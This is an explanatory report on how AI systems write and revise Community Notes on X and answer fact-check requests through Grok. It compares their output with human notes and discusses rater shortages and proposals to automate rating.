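Fact-checkers who can assess ten claims a day will fall behind if AI produces a thousand, even if the total audience stays the same. But AI can also write corrections. On X, AI accounts already propose community notes for people to rate, and the platform's chatbot, Grok, replies to users who ask it whether a post is true.

### How an AI account writes a note

X admitted its first AI note writer in September 2025. Anyone can build one, as Miller, Baxter and their colleagues on X's Community Notes team explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). X gives these writers lists of posts that users have doubted, by requesting a note or asking Grok about them. The smallest list has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. New AI writers start with the smallest list and get larger ones once raters have approved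 enough of their notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe in full how one AI system writes Community Notes. Grok searches the web and X for evidence about a post, and GPT-5-mini then decides whether the post needs a note. It rejected 29.0 per cent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9 per cent for lack of evidence. If it decides that a note is needed, it drafts one, and software checks the length, the links and whether the wording sounds like opinion. An earlier system, which nathanpmyoung describes in *World's First AI Community Note*, also opens the page it cites to check that the text supports the note.

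People rate AI-written notes under the same bridging rule as any other note, and the rating form labels them as written by AI. X limits how many notes each AI writer can propose a day according to its success rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a rate of 10 per cent can propose 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent can propose 500.

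X also runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer, which uses models trained on past notes and ratings to predict which posts will get a successful note and which drafts raters will approve. After proposing a note, it checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. By X's own measurements for June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown to the public, while its notes received 22 per cent of the ratings.

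### AI notes and human notes compared

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours light regulation, covers X's data from September 2025 to March 2026. X had approved 27 AI accounts, and 24 of them wrote a total of 31,464 notes. These made up 7.4 per cent of all notes but 13.9 per cent of those shown. The AI accounts' monthly output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February, while human output stayed fairly stable.

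| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Political notes shown to the public | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Median time from proposal to first verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used for each note shown | 304 | 908 |

The difference in speed could be due to chance, and it leaves out the time before anyone proposed a note.

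X's rules explain part of the gap in the first row. AI writers can only submit notes that call a post misleading. About 18 per cent of human notes said that a post was not misleading, and X never shows those. Excluding them raises the human rate from 8.9 to about 11 per cent, still well below the AI rate.

AI writers also choose from posts that users have already doubted, while people can write about anything. Li and Bakker removed this difference by comparing 1,614 notes that their AI writer proposed between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 notes that people proposed on the same posts. This time the human notes did better, with X showing 18.0 per cent of them and 13.1 per cent of the AI notes.

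Timing probably explains much of this reversal. The AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both a human and an AI note, the human note usually came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. X's formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker examined the individual ratings, on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"). AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human ones among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. This matters because a note needs support from both sides. When they recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The advantage is real but small, and both averages are far below the 0.40 a note needs to appear.

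These results measure raters' preferences, which do not always match accuracy. Raters who had reservations about a note called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones, but they were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (36.6 per cent compared with 25.7 per cent). R Street found the same weakness in an AI note that correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

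Li and Bakker's AI writer had its largest advantage on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, because it had no specialised tools for detecting such content.

A mistaken AI-written note can spread before raters reject it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, one of the most active AI writers proposed a false note about footage of a "No Kings" protest. Users took a screenshot of the note and spread its false claim before raters had finished evaluating it.

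### Drafts that people help to revise

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which are drafted by AI and revised with people's help. When one of X's top note writers flags a post, Grok drafts a note based on the post, its replies and any existing notes. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The system may then write a new version. It readily replaces a draft that raters have rejected, but rarely replaces one they have approved. The note becomes final after two weeks without a change.

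In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all 19,146 versions of notes written by 5 May, on 10,600 posts. People disputed a factual claim in about 40 per cent of suggestions and argued about whether the post needed a note in another 21 per cent. Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable. Grok adopted 37.7 per cent of criticisms of sources, but only 1.2 per cent of moral or personal judgements. In nearly 5 per cent of suggestions, people objected to any use of AI in Community Notes, and these suggestions rarely changed a draft.

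The final versions of notes scored higher on average than first drafts, and notes with more versions improved more. Part of the gain may come from a change of raters, since only 40.9 per cent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Notes that attract more attention may also be revised more often, so the number of revisions may not itself explain the improvement.

Only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes were shown to the public, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human notes over the same period. The most likely reason is a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and Miller and colleagues say that a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear. At least half of these notes therefore had little chance of appearing, however good the final draft was.

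Collaborative notes do reach posts that other contributors neglect. About three-quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note.

### A note writer for the midterms

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes the practical difficulties. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI writer that looks for note requests about US elections. Several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before raters see it.

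An AI that writes corrections can easily check when polling places close. Rumours about something that has just happened are harder to check, because somebody first has to find out what happened and publish it. Even then, the AI may not be able to read it, because social media platforms and many state and local government websites block automated visitors. In the Ohio case, the county clerk might explain on Facebook that the ballots were safe in the courthouse. Any Facebook user could read this, but DiResta's bot might have to wait for a local reporter to repeat it.

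AI writers generally depend heavily on work by journalists and fact-checkers. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7 per cent of its notes and Snopes in 3.9 per cent, while human writers cited Reuters in 1.6 per cent of theirs and Snopes in 0.7 per cent.

Even a well-sourced note may not appear. During the Los Angeles mayoral vote count, an influencer used screenshots of changing totals to suggest that officials were rigging the result against candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the story, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. People and AI accounts both proposed notes, but raters did not agree on any of them.

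X's limits on output could discourage AI writers from addressing claims about divisive subjects. If most notes on such a subject fail, a writer that specialises in it will have a low success rate and so a small daily allowance. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes a bot that concentrates on political misinformation, and expects it to score poorly with raters.

DiResta also found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Several months earlier, Indicator had calculated that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described their operators as hobbyists and researchers. The R Street Institute described the most productive writers as mostly small operators, but acknowledged that it could not tell who ran them. Outsiders can build AI writers, but X's Community Writer produces most of the notes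 people see, according to X's own measurements for June.

### Asking Grok

Users who don't want to wait for a note can ask Grok by tagging it in a reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that requests to check a post made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity, another AI service on X, between February and September 2025. *@Grok Is This True?*, an early version of the study, reported that the two services received about 1.67 million such requests in English.

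Grok is much faster than Community Notes. In the early-2026 data from *Fact-check?*, its median reply took 59 seconds, while the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts that users asked Grok about ever displayed a note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a visible note.

Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate. It rated as true 51.4 per cent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the same sample, but X's rules kept all of them hidden.

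Grok's accuracy is harder to establish. In the early version of the study by Renault and colleagues, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 54.5 per cent of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. In a revised version, which *Fact-check?* cites, the sample was 188 posts and Grok agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another, 57.9 compared with 59.3 per cent. The low agreement among the fact-checkers suggests that many of the posts had no simple verdict. The revised test used Grok-3, so newer versions may do better.

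Chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both assessed and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6 per cent. Grok's reasoning is often hard for readers to check, because only 30.4 per cent of its answers in the *Fact-check?* data named a source or included a link.

Tests of other chatbots have also produced mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that, in January, eleven leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 per cent of the time. In August, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots and search engines with 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. The chatbots did surprisingly well, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

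A chatbot's answer depends partly on the evidence it can find. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested how well 15 models matched PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models did poorly on their own but better when given selected evidence. Full Fact asked several chatbots about false stories before and after it published fact-checks of them. Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used Full Fact's article to give the right answer about fake images of the Earth, but two other Gemini models were still wrong.

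### Who sees the answer

In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Few people other than the asker see most of Grok's replies on X. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. By comparison, the average post with a Community Note in the study by Slaughter and colleagues got about a million views after its note appeared. A few of Grok's replies may reach far more people than the median reply does, but they still appear in the thread, where people scrolling past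 the original post will not see them.

Users' delay in asking Grok to verify a post reduces the benefit of a fast reply. Bobek and colleagues found that users typically waited about six hours after a post appeared before asking. By then, posts that later get a note have already gained nearly half of the reposts they will get in their first 36 hours.

### Cheap drafts and scarce raters

AI has increased the number of notes drafted, and probably the number that people see. X showed 86.0 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. In June, 42 per cent of posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a human. But these figures do not show how many notes people would have written without AI.

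Grok may have reduced the number of Community Notes volunteers. In a study reported by Indicator, Zhou and Hou projected earlier trends in the program past the chatbot's launch on X. Over the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all lower than projected. Other changes at X could have contributed to the shortfall. Any loss of raters matters more now that software can write some of the notes.

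AI notes make better use of raters' time than human notes. R Street's figures are close to 900 ratings for each human note shown and 300 for each AI note. At those rates, volunteers who supplied 90,000 ratings a day could approve 100 human notes or 300 AI notes. But once AI had written enough good drafts to use all 90,000 ratings, further drafts would only leave fewer ratings for each. This is already happening on X, where the number of proposed notes has grown much faster than the number of ratings. Arora and colleagues likewise argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing notes to evaluating them.

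More ratings would solve only part of the problem. Of the notes on X that still needed more ratings in June, 54 per cent had fewer than ten ratings. The rest had at least ten but no verdict. Some of these may be weak, and others, like those about the Los Angeles count, may be accurate even though people disagree about them.

AI writers have not removed the delay in correcting posts. Posts on X's largest list were typically about three hours old when they first appeared on it. If a note takes another six hours to get a verdict, it appears roughly nine hours after the post, when most of the reposts have usually happened. Coverage also remains low on some subjects. NewsGuard found that most of the false election posts it examined on X had no note, even though AI accounts had been writing notes there for more than a year.

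### Proposals to automate rating

X's approach follows *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. Software already influences which notes people rate, because the Community Writer discards drafts and deletes notes that it predicts will fail. It can therefore remove a note that raters would eventually have approved, but it cannot make a note public.

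The R Street Institute proposes going further and adding AI raters. Developers would train several models on past human ratings, with each model representing a different political viewpoint. The models would assess new notes and help direct people to the most promising ones. X would label the AI ratings, give them less weight than human ones and check them regularly for bias.

One objection to AI raters is that they may all make the same mistakes. If five independent raters are each wrong about a note 10 per cent of the time, a majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, a majority will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single rater. Models that imitate a Democrat and a Republican could still share training data and rely on the same faulty article. If the note's writer also uses the same model as the raters, the raters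 may approve the note's errors because they make the same ones.

Training on past ratings could also preserve the habits of human raters. Volunteers on X neglect vaccine claims that are hard to check, so a model that predicts their behaviour might have the same gap. The model would also have no more information than the note's writer about an event that nobody has yet reported. People may trust notes because real opponents have agreed on them, and agreement between simulated opponents might not earn the same trust, even if it were equally accurate.

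The other main objection is that X would control every stage if it also ran the raters. It already decides which posts AI writers see, sets the rules for displaying notes and, using Grok models that it trains, writes about half of the notes that the public sees. Its owner, Elon Musk, has a stake in the outcome because he has spread several of the false election claims that notes missed. X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring algorithm, and has released the Community Writer's software, so outsiders could discover some kinds of manipulation, though perhaps only after an election.

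Other proposals would make better use of human raters. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward when a collaborative note changes, so that each version does not start from zero, and notifying earlier raters of the new version. The R Street Institute suggests giving raters notes from authors with good records first. It estimates that if 7,040 neglected AI notes had received enough ratings, about 6,200 more notes would have become visible. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the neglected notes would succeed as often as those that had already reached a verdict. The institute also suggests rewarding accurate raters with badges, extra features or free subscriptions, but warns that valuable rewards would give people a reason to cheat.
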